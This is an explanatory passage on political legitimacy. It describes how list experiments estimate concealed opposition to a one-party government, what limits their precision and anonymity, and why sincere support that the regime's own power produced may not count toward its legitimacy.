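The party's defenders can also point to public opinion. If most people say they are satisfied with their government, outsiders may seem arrogant to question its right to rule. But survey respondents in a one-party state may wonder who else will read their answers, and may express loyalty because it is safer.

Political scientists use list experiments to reduce this fear. Suppose researchers divide 2,000 adults at random into two groups. People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and say how many are true but not which. People in the other group see the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the government". If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second group's is 2.1, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% support the government, though no one has had to say directly whether they do. If 80% say yes when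 asked directly, then about one person in ten seems to be hiding a lack of support.

The anonymity makes the estimate less precise. With a typical spread of answers, the 70% in this example would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, compared with less than two for a direct question to all 2,000 people. A gap of ten points could therefore be largely chance, but a gap of thirty could not. The method also doesn't protect everyone. Someone who owns no bicycle and agrees with none of the other statements has to answer "none", which reveals that she is an opponent. If she is frightened, she may add one to her total, and the method will then overstate support.

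Suppose a survey measured support perfectly and found that 70% of people sincerely supported the government. This would show what people believe about the government's legitimacy, but it wouldn't justify the government's treatment of the minority it imprisons. Williams also argued that acceptance doesn't count in a government's favour if the government's own power produced it. A woman who has read only approved newspapers since childhood, and who has seen every critic of the party she knows of lose his job, may sincerely support it, but she has had very little chance to form a different view.
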